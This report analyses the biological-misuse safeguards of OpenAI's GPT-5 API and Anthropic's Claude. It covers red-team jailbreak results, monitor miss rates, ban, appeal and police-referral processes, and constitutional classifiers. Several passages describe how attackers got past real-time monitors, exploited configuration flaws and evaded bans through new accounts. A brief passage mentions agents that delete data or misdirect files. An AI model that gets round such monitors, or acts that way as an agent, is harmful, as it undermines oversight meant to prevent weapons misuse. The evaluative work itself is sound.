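Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, provided a larger test. Its participants made 28,367 attempts to get GPT-5 to answer ten sets of bioweapons questions and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI grouped the reports into six kinds of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two were harmless answers wrongly graded as successes.

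The monitor caught all 58 harmful answers in the sample. If those were 58 independent cases, a miss rate above about 5% would be unlikely. But the sample contained only six kinds of jailbreak, and answers obtained with the same kind may closely resemble one another. If the monitor either catches or misses each kind as a whole, catching all six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%. The test is good evidence that the monitor could handle the methods these participants found, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a new one.

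It does provide the only published check of any size on how the monitors handled GPT-5's own answers. OpenAI reused the monitors' scores from ChatGPT agent instead of retesting them, even though it had trained GPT-5 to respond differently. Earlier models usually either answered or refused. GPT-5 is trained to give as much help as safety allows, perhaps by explaining a technique in general terms while leaving out the practical detail. OpenAI calls these responses safe completions.

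This training seems to have made the model safer even without the monitors. On difficult prompts from red-teamers, gpt-5-thinking alone gave an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. When red-teamers compared the two models' answers on bioweapons topics, they judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time. But partial answers may be harder for a monitor to classify than outright refusals, because more of them fall near the boundary between general explanation and practical help. It was therefore worth checking whether the old scores still held for GPT-5. The Gray Swan review covers only answers the monitors missed, not how many acceptable answers they blocked. OpenAI later extended the same safeguards to its programming model, GPT-5-Codex.

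FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the API, and its account of the results differs in emphasis from OpenAI's. In the system card, OpenAI reports several partial vulnerabilities and a "potential" attack that bypassed the monitoring system but made the model's answers substantially worse. OpenAI says FAR.AI found no complete jailbreak that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers. In its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI writes that "we managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards". It adds that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before releasing the model, and that the safeguards were stronger than those on o3.

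The two accounts can both be true. An attack can get past every automated check and still yield answers too poor to be much use, and a later ban is not a real-time safeguard. Still, someone who read only the system card would probably be more reassured than someone who read both accounts. OpenAI says it was still working on some of FAR.AI's findings and would strengthen the system after launch. It refers readers to the card's section on remaining risks for any vulnerabilities it had not fixed, but that section describes only broad categories.

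### Would the attacker have been banned?

UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's training without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output from all but one, which OpenAI was still patching at launch. OpenAI replied, as it had with ChatGPT agent, that anyone developing that attack in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually been banned.

The Gray Swan results give the reply some support. Participants were blocked once every four messages on average and needed about 102 attempts for each successful report. Even if every attempt had been a single message, that would be about 25 blocks for each success, so an ordinary attacker working from one account would be easy to notice. UK AISI's later attacks also triggered many flags.

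But the reply works only if the ban comes before the attacker has a working jailbreak and enough answers to do harm. UK AISI's tests could not show whether it would, because OpenAI had switched off bans for them. "Eventually" could mean after an hour or after a month. A slow ban is less worrying under OpenAI's threat model, in which a novice would need help over a long period. However, a more skilled person might need only a few good answers.

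The reply also depends on failed attempts leaving a trace, which they did not always do. According to OpenAI, the problems UK AISI reported included configuration vulnerabilities that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed them, but until then someone could have used them to avoid at least some of the flags on which a ban depends. OpenAI cannot be certain that UK AISI found every flaw of this kind.

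In the API, OpenAI also has to attribute flags to the right person. If the attacker is one of many end users and the developer does not send identifiers, the flags are attributed to the developer. OpenAI may first respond by recommending identifiers, and it can only start counting that person's flags once the developer has added them. The argument is much stronger for an attacker with a personal account than for one of a large app's many customers. UK AISI's test, at least as OpenAI reports it, did not try to reproduce the case of an attacker using a large app.

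A jailbreak keeps working until OpenAI patches it, even if OpenAI quickly bans the account used to develop it. Someone who obtains a finished jailbreak can skip most of the trial and error that would have drawn attention. OpenAI therefore needs to repair the safeguard as well as ban the person who broke it, and its case for GPT-5 relies on both.

Reporting on ChatGPT suggests that bans sometimes come too late to prevent a harmful answer. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, hundreds of users had asked the chatbot since the summer of 2025 how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but those users already had the guides. ChatGPT users have accounts with OpenAI,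 so it should have been easier to identify them than people who use a developer's app through the API.

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) reported that journalists had got past the guardrails of four OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini, and generated hundreds of responses. This shows that people outside OpenAI's testing programmes could find weaknesses after launch. It does not overturn the red-team results, because a count of responses is not comparable with OpenAI's count of practically useful ones.

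Later OpenAI models appear harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it below an estimated $14,000. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted that a universal jailbreak had nevertheless made the same model help with cyberattacks.

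## OpenAI's published steps from a delayed answer to loss of access

OpenAI's argument that it would eventually ban an attacker depends on what it does after its monitors flag a request. Its developer guide *Safety checks* describes these steps. Some apply to the developer's whole organisation. Others apply to a single end user, and OpenAI can take these only if the developer sends safety identifiers.

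### Seven days to stop the requests

OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly score high, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI does not publish the score that counts as high or how many high scores lead to a warning. It also leaves unclear whether the error affects only the risky requests or the developer's other traffic too.

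The warning gives an honest developer a week to find the cause, but it also lets a dishonest one know that OpenAI has noticed. That risk is limited because the monitor still checks answers during the week, and OpenAI reserves the right to limit or block an account for suspicious activity. A week is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a novice to need. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI can count only the requests its monitor flags as risky, so a developer with a working jailbreak might never get a warning.

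### From a delayed answer to a permanent block

Normally an answer appears on the user's screen as the model writes it. If OpenAI suspects an individual end user, it may hold the answer back while it runs additional checks. If the answer passes, the text begins to appear. Otherwise, OpenAI sends none of it. OpenAI calls this an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" and advises developers to show a loading spinner while the user waits.

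For a "high confidence policy violation", OpenAI blocks the identifier. Every later request that uses it returns an error, and OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

The penalty jumps sharply from a short wait to a block with no end date. OpenAI can also issue a warning about an identifier, but the guide includes no temporary suspension for an end user. In the guide, OpenAI doesn't define "high confidence" or promise that a person will review the case before the block. A person may well be involved, though, since the GPT-5 system card mentions human review of end users.

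### A tutoring app with one persistent offender

Suppose a tutoring app has 10,000 students who send 50,000 messages a day between them. One student keeps asking for help growing a dangerous virus, and ten of that student's messages score as high-risk each day.

If the developer does not send identifiers, all 50,000 messages reach OpenAI under the developer's name. After enough high scores, the developer gets the warning email and has about a week to find the student. Over that week, the student sends 70 of the app's 350,000 messages, or one in 5,000. A developer with good records can search them, but cannot use OpenAI's monitor to do so. OpenAI suggests that developers who receive a warning consider using its moderation tool to look for content that may break its rules.

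If the search fails, the developer could switch off biology for everyone, which would stop the offender but also block every student revising for a biology exam. If the developer does nothing, all 10,000 students lose the tutor, including the 9,999 who have done nothing wrong. Adding identifiers when the warning arrives might still save the app, because the offender will probably keep asking and could then be identified.

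If the developer has sent identifiers from the start, OpenAI can delay the student's answers, withhold the ones that fail the check and eventually block that student's identifier. The other 9,999 students should notice nothing. This gives the developer a strong reason to use identifiers, because without them it could lose all 10,000 users instead of one.

However, OpenAI has blocked a code, so the student can still open another account. If the app creates its codes from email addresses, a student who registers with a new address gets a new code and looks like a new user to OpenAI. OpenAI tells developers to have controls that prevent this, and reminds them that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

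Suppose OpenAI takes three days to block each new account. After 30 days, the student has used ten identifiers, and the app appears to have ten offenders. The developer and all 10,000 students could then lose access because of one person, which identifiers were supposed to prevent.

A developer can make new accounts harder to open by asking for more at registration. OpenAI suggests linking the service to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook login, though it accepts that this will not suit every product. It would work poorly for a tutoring app, since many school pupils have no LinkedIn account or credit card. Accounts issued through schools would probably work better.

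OpenAI handles repeat accounts itself in ChatGPT but leaves them to the developer in the API. This is reasonable because only the developer has the registration records, though a small tutoring company probably has little experience keeping out a determined person.

### Notices to developers and users

A developer can have OpenAI send an automatic notice when it acts against an identifier. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* reference page lists one notice for a warning and another for a deactivation. Each contains a case number, which the developer's software can use to retrieve a short record called a safety case. According to OpenAI's *Safety* reference page, the record gives the date, the identifier, the type of notice and a reason, which may be blank. OpenAI handles these notices at the organisation level, so a developer has to set them up separately from notices about a project.

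The warning could be very useful because the developer can speak to the student or suspend the account before OpenAI imposes a permanent block. But the record has no field for the request that caused the warning, so the tutoring company would know which student to investigate but would have to read that student's messages to find out what went wrong. If the reason is blank, the company might struggle to tell a serious attempt from a keen student's biology questions. If it does not keep students' messages, it could not check at all.

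OpenAI has no direct contact with the student, who sees whatever the app displays. OpenAI suggests that developers show a spinner during the delay, but gives them no message to show a blocked user. A student could wait, see a generic error and assume the app is broken.

In its help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which also covers the API, OpenAI tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean it has found a violation. An earlier version of the article included the message OpenAI shows when an answer fails the check: "This content can't be shown". A developer could copy both the explanation and the message for its own users.

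In the article, OpenAI also advises users to retry with a narrower request focused on safety, prevention or analysis, and to leave out unnecessary procedural details. It adds that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. This advice may be enough for a student who wants to know how a vaccine works, but it is much less helpful to someone troubleshooting an experiment, who usually needs to ask about the procedure.

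### Contesting a mistaken block

If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a harmless request, the person affected can contact its support team. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model and product, the time of the request, the request ID if available, a brief description of the task, and the name or ID of any organisation involved. A student using the tutoring app would know very little of this, so in practice the developer would have to decide that the student's problem was worth reporting and make the complaint.

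A developer who receives a warning or loses an account can appeal through the link in OpenAI's email, or through a separate form if the email is unavailable. OpenAI asks for account details and an explanation of why the decision was wrong, and says it does not guarantee that a review will restore the account. It sets no deadline for its reply, so a developer given seven days to fix a problem could lose access over a mistaken warning before OpenAI answers the appeal.

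Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, several developers reported on its developer forum that the API rejected even the single word "Hello" as a possible policy violation (*Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, 2025). One of them got the error on 15 August and again on 21 August. OpenAI's support team replied that its classifiers look for patterns such as jailbreaks and certain biology and chemistry workflows, and sometimes flag safe prompts by mistake. It also said that the same error message could result from content rules, a classifier or a restriction on the account, and that it had no date for a fix.

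The thread is weak evidence that a biology classifier was at fault. If a classifier had flagged the word "Hello" itself, every customer should have had the problem, so a restriction or technical fault on particular accounts seems more likely. The thread is better evidence about the appeals process, because after six days the developer had neither a solution nor an explanation of what was wrong with the account. Six days is most of the period that OpenAI usually gives an organisation to correct its traffic.

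A wrongly blocked end user is in a worse position. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse an enforcement action if an appeal succeeds. It is hard to see how it can keep that promise for an identifier it cannot unblock. Perhaps the promise covers only people with OpenAI accounts, or the word "currently" means that OpenAI intends to build a way to lift these blocks. Until it does, OpenAI could admit a mistake and still be unable to restore the student's code. The developer could presumably issue a new code, but OpenAI tells developers to keep blocked users out and makes no exception for mistakes, so a developer would be wise to get OpenAI's agreement first.

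Mistakes also accumulate when blocks are permanent. If OpenAI wrongly blocked 100 identifiers a month across all the apps that use its models, it would have shut out 3,600 harmless users after three years. If each block lasted seven days, only about 23 would be shut out at any one time. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI publishes no error rate for its blocks.

Acting only on high-confidence violations should keep the monthly number down, since one stray flag is unlikely to lead to action. But it may not protect a virologist whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the monitor, because repeated flags could look like a high-confidence violation. OpenAI directs life sciences developers who need fewer restrictions to a special access programme, which helps only those who know about it and meet its criteria.

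### Which models the steps cover

The guide still describes requests to GPT-5 and the loss of access to it, although OpenAI has released several newer models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra reached developers in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. The guide's sample code uses GPT-6.1 Terra, which was released in October.

The steps probably cover the newer models too, because OpenAI published them in June 2026 under the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward". Cutting a developer off from a 2025 model over biological misuse would also make little sense if a stronger one stayed available.

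Still, the old wording makes it hard to tell how far a penalty extends. OpenAI says it completely blocks an offending identifier from "OpenAI model access", but it describes the resulting error only for GPT-5 requests, so the tutoring company can't tell whether a blocked student could still use a part of the app that runs on a smaller model. It would be safest to assume the student couldn't. OpenAI also warns that its enforcement criteria may change as it releases new models, and it has begun to treat risky accounts more strictly with some of them.

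### Cybersecurity and misbehaving agents

OpenAI has separate rules for biology and cybersecurity, which are easy to confuse because both mention seven days. Under the biology rules, an organisation usually has seven days to stop the risky requests before it loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access and tells developers to contact support if they need it back "before the 7-day period ends", so seven days appears to be the length of the restriction in that case.

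The cybersecurity rules are also more lenient toward individual users. If a developer sends identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the affected user after human review and warnings. In the biology guide, OpenAI promises neither review nor warnings before a permanent block. OpenAI may consider a mistake in biology more dangerous and therefore prefer to block suspected users permanently. But if it can restore a user's access after a cybersecurity restriction, its inability to unblock an identifier in biology is probably not purely technical.

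A third system monitors AI agents for misinterpreted instructions, which can lead an agent to delete data or send sensitive files to the wrong place, for example. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the user broke a rule. OpenAI calls these notices safety alerts, whereas a safety case concerns a warning or deactivation for a user's identifier. A tutoring company that confused the two might suspend a student over something the software did. Safety alerts include the ID of the request involved, which would be just as useful to a developer in a biology case.

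## Manual review, bans and reports to the police

When software flags an account for possible biological misuse, a person may have to decide whether its owner is planning an attack or doing ordinary research. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company's staff handle flagged ChatGPT accounts. The post is mainly about violence but also mentions OpenAI's ban on weapons development. The ChatGPT agent system card adds a few details about biology.

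### Who reads a flagged conversation

OpenAI staff trained on its policies review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence, or send the case for closer review. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut the user off immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

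Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Behavioural experts can help judge whether a person is likely to be violent, but someone also has to judge the biology. OpenAI says that biothreat experts take part in human review for ChatGPT agent. It does not say how many there are, or whether they see every biology case or only those that other staff pass on. If other staff choose the cases, reviewers with no background in biology may be unable to tell a routine vaccine protocol from help with a dangerous virus, and so may not realise that a case needs an expert.

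Manual review also takes time. In the earlier example of a million biology conversations, the monitor raised 10,083 flags, nearly all of them false. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 forty-hour weeks. OpenAI could shorten the queue by starting with accounts that have repeated flags. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. That story is not specifically about biology, and OpenAI may staff its biology reviews better.

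OpenAI has also worked on helping ChatGPT itself detect risks of self-harm and violence that only become clear over time, and says it may explore similar methods for biology. Until it does, detecting a slow biological project presumably depends more on the systems and people that review accounts.

Reviewers of API traffic have less information, because they may know the end user only by a code and, under a zero data retention agreement, may have no stored conversation to read.

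### The two-day drill

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its enforcement process by running two days of its own red-teamers' traffic through automated and human review. Every red-teamer active in those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and OpenAI's user operations team manually reviewed and banned the accounts.

In the drill, the attackers' traffic led to a human review and the reviewers closed the accounts, so the process worked from end to end at least once. That was worth checking because OpenAI's response to some of the jailbreaks found in testing is that a real attacker would have been banned.

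But OpenAI does not say how long the bans took, how many accounts were involved or whether the reviewers knew about the drill. Sixteen specialists took part in its main search for biological jailbreaks. Even if all 16 were active on those two days, a process that misses one attacker in six would still catch all of them about 5% of the time. The specialists were also trying to get as much forbidden help as they could, whereas a careful attacker might spread the same questions over months.

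The drill could not measure false bans, because every account belonged to someone attacking the safeguards. A reviewer who banned everybody would have had a perfect score. A better test would include accounts of working virologists and count how many the reviewers left alone. It would also run at normal volume, with the usual backlog of other cases, and would let the banned red-teamers try to regain access.

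### Bans over biology

There is little public information about bans for biological misuse. In the best-known examples, reported by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons or biological weapons.

OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse it has stopped. According to Gizmodo, the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Gizmodo's examples include an organised crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, and a Russian political influence operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report prominently featured a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The account's activity revealed a covert influence campaign.

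These cases are a poor guide to how well OpenAI would find a biological attacker. An influence operation has to publish its material, and OpenAI notes that such groups typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. Investigators can therefore look for evidence outside ChatGPT. A novice trying to grow a virus at home has no reason to post about it, so the conversations may be the only evidence a provider sees.

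### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented case of an AI company deciding whether to call the police involved gun violence rather than biology. On 10 February 2026, according to Canadian authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

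Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as warning signs. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

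The software found the account and people reviewed it, but what they decided and who made the decision are in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 complaints filed that September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

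OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not directly say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Without the chat history, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI ignored clear evidence or made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly.

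### Keeping a banned user out

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, says Van Rootselaar used "various accounts" after the ban.

In complaints quoted by Futurism, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told banned users how to open a new account, so "there were no safeguards to evade". This conflicts with O'Leary's description of a detection system. Either way, an 18-year-old whom OpenAI had banned over violent conversations regained access, and the company did not notice for months.

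This failure weakens OpenAI's argument that bans would stop someone seeking biological help over weeks or months. If the company cannot link a new account to the old one, the person starts again with no flags, and a reviewer sees only the questions from the new account. OpenAI identifies the use of multiple accounts as a weakness that a biological attacker might exploit. One failure does not show how often OpenAI's countermeasures fail, but the company has not published their success rate.

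### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police referrals "several months" before O'Leary's letter of 26 February. Under the new criteria, a case can qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

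OpenAI changed its criteria after banning Van Rootselaar but, by its own account, months before the letter, and so before the shooting. If it had reviewed old bans then, it might have told the police in time. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon says the company will now review previously flagged cases under the new standard, though an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Reviewing old cases would also make sense in biology whenever the company improves a monitor or learns of a new jailbreak.

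OpenAI has since begun to disclose its referrals to law enforcement. It reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the referrals concerned biology. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027.

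### How early to tell the police

For biological misuse, OpenAI says only that it may notify the police in "extreme cases", which it does not define. If it applies the same test as for violence, the word "imminent" is a problem. Someone who owns a gun can act the same day, but a novice trying to make a virus may be months from succeeding. If a company waits until the danger is imminent, the person could already have most of what they need.

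Another argument for reporting early is that a banned user keeps what they have already learned and can still use another company's model. The police can find out who the person is, whether they have bought equipment and whether they have threatened anyone. A provider has very little of this information, so it may be wrong to expect its reviewers to determine intent before they contact the police.

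The case against reporting users to the police is that most people who ask alarming questions are harmless. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that if the standard for reporting is too low, users could face police investigations or worse because of what they wrote in private. He argues that a duty to report would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents, and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning the account, but he thinks people should judge OpenAI on its process and whether the company followed it.

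Geist's worry has some merit in biology. Suppose each of the 10,083 flagged conversations came from a different person, and reviewers reported 1% of the harmless ones. The police would receive the names of about 100 innocent people and at most 84 dangerous ones. Many of the innocent people would probably be biologists, who might reasonably stop using AI for their work.

Intent seems a better standard for reporting users to the police than how soon an attack might come. If a user says they want to hurt people and asks for help growing a virus, a provider has good reason to tell the police even if success is a year away. If a user only asks technical questions, however worrying, a biologist should look at the case first. This standard would still miss attackers who never mention their purpose, including all careful ones.

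Geist proposes that companies disclose the standards they use and publish yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. If those standards look too strict, he wants governments to develop uniform ones. OpenAI already publishes similar totals in other areas, such as the 28 emergency government requests for user data that its *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a yearly count of bans, successful appeals and police referrals in biological cases.

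### What the law requires

In the United States, the clear legal duty concerns child sexual exploitation. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* says OpenAI's investigators looked for such material because the law required it. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the following quarter. The gap is not surprising, because software can recognise a known image, whereas reviewers have to infer a biological plot from questions that may be innocent.

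The US appears to have no comparable duty to report a user's suspected biological misuse. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator who now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told Bond that the Tumbler Ridge case exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He objected that the only people scrutinizing safety systems are those who profit from the technology. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for Canada-wide rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

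The European Union comes closer to a general duty to report. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This could cover a biological plot if the AI service counts as a hosting service under the act.

A reporting duty would be harder to carry out for the API than for ChatGPT. If the suspect uses a developer's app, OpenAI may be able to give the police only the conversations, the developer's details and a code for the user. The police would then have to ask the developer to match the code to a person, and a developer that doesn't require users to register may not have a name to give.

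## Claude: real-time classifiers backed by later review of traffic

Anthropic activated its biological safeguards for Claude in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires for any model that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Classifiers check each exchange while Claude is answering, and slower systems check afterwards for anything the classifiers missed.

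Like OpenAI, Anthropic acted as a precaution. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could no longer rule it out. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic counts only the harm a model adds to what attackers could do with the tools of 2023, whereas OpenAI uses 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as its baseline.

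### Why universal jailbreaks matter more than leaked facts

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an attacker much like the one OpenAI describes, a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic's main target, like OpenAI's, is therefore the universal jailbreak, which could supply help for a whole project. Its classifiers often block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin, but they are not designed to do so.

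Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, because a jailbreak that produces vague or wrong answers is of little use to a beginner. When Anthropic wrote its policy, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks. It reads the ASL-3 standard as requiring "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to a weapon, and does not claim to block every path.

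Anthropic acknowledges a gap in this reasoning. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out over months without the model. Anthropic provisionally leaves such cases out of its main analysis because, it argues, a person with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, but it becomes less safe as models provide more help in each interaction, a change SecureBio's virologists had noticed in ChatGPT agent.

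### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic calls its detectors Constitutional Classifiers because each begins with a written "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: those that are prohibited, those that are clearly fine, and those that could be legitimate but also bear on a biological threat. A language model writes large numbers of example questions and answers for each group. Anthropic uses these synthetic examples to train other language models to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones. To change how much biology the classifiers block, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain them.

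*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for what the user sends and another for what the model writes. The output classifier rescores the answer after each new token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate whether it is heading towards harmful content. If the score crosses a cut-off, the system stops the answer.

As with OpenAI's checks during generation, the reader may already have the opening lines when the classifier stops an answer. These lines are often general, so stopping part-way may lose little safety, but this depends on how early the classifier detects that the answer is leading to harmful content.

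### What Sharma and colleagues found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 red-teamers to attack an early version of the system. The red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the test questions in roughly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built another.

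On a set of synthetic jailbreak attempts, the newer version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours usually quoted alongside these figures apply to the stricter version.

Anthropic then opened a system of this kind to public testing, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four answered all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50.

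The four had not found a method that worked every time. Even after seven successes, they needed at least three more hours for the last question. At that rate, an attacker with 36 questions would need 108 hours. The four also relied on an automated grader to judge whether an answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question. A real attacker has no such grader and may not recognise a wrong answer until an experiment fails.

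The jailbroken answers were also less complete. Their average scores across the eight questions add up to about 69% of the total for a model without safeguards. Anthropic describes the unguarded model as consistently much better, although the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one question. Anthropic concedes that participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, so the rules of the contest probably explain some of the missing detail.

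These results may not apply to Claude for two further reasons. The questions concerned chemistry, while the first classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biology. Anthropic also deployed smaller classifiers, tuned to raise fewer false alarms, which it admits could make them easier to beat.

### A cheaper second version

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), replaced the earlier output classifier, which evaluated an answer on its own, with an exchange classifier that evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The conversation matters because a passage that looks harmless alone can be harmful as a reply to a particular question.

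Reading every exchange this way takes a lot of computation, so the researchers split the work into stages. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. The researchers also trained activation classifiers, which use the model's internal activity, and combined their scores with those of the ordinary classifiers.

The staged system used one-fortieth as much compute as the researchers' exchange classifier did when it read everything. A saving of that size would result if the first stage used almost no compute and passed one exchange in 40 to the more demanding classifier. The system refused 0.05% of requests in production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming the researchers found strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

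OpenAI's topical classifier sends all the biology it detects to the reasoning monitor. Anthropic's first stage flags only exchanges that look suspicious, so most harmless biology should never reach the second stage. But this is a harder classification task than detecting biology, and if the first stage misses a harmful exchange, no stronger classifier examines it in real time.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same arrangement in Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, but for cybersecurity. An activation classifier screens every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which evaluates both the input and the output.

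### Tests before Opus 4 went out

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran its near-final classifiers on several sets of biology questions. It counted a block if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer.

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
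| Exchanges from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful questions rewritten with known jailbreak methods, 10,000 examples in all | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn out substantial detail | 98.3% |

The last row is the most useful evidence on jailbreaks, because people wrote those attacks to win money. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them. The new classifiers therefore missed about a quarter as many. But Anthropic already had all these attacks on file, so the test is weak evidence about methods nobody had tried yet.

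The score on the virology test is harder to interpret because the test's makers left out clearly hazardous information, and much of what remains is laboratory troubleshooting that a working virologist might need. The classifiers blocked 72.3% of the test, which probably means that they both cover dangerous topics thoroughly and interfere with a great deal of ordinary virology.

### Reading the traffic again later

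Anthropic can use a slower and more capable classifier after an exchange ends, when nobody is waiting for an answer, which it calls offline monitoring. This classifier can find jailbreaks that the real-time check missed, and Anthropic can then use those examples to improve the real-time check. It also lets Anthropic estimate how often harmful answers get through and how often the classifiers block harmless ones. Offline monitoring cannot take back an answer, and it works only on text that Anthropic can store and read, which is one reason the company keeps data from its strongest models for 30 days by default.

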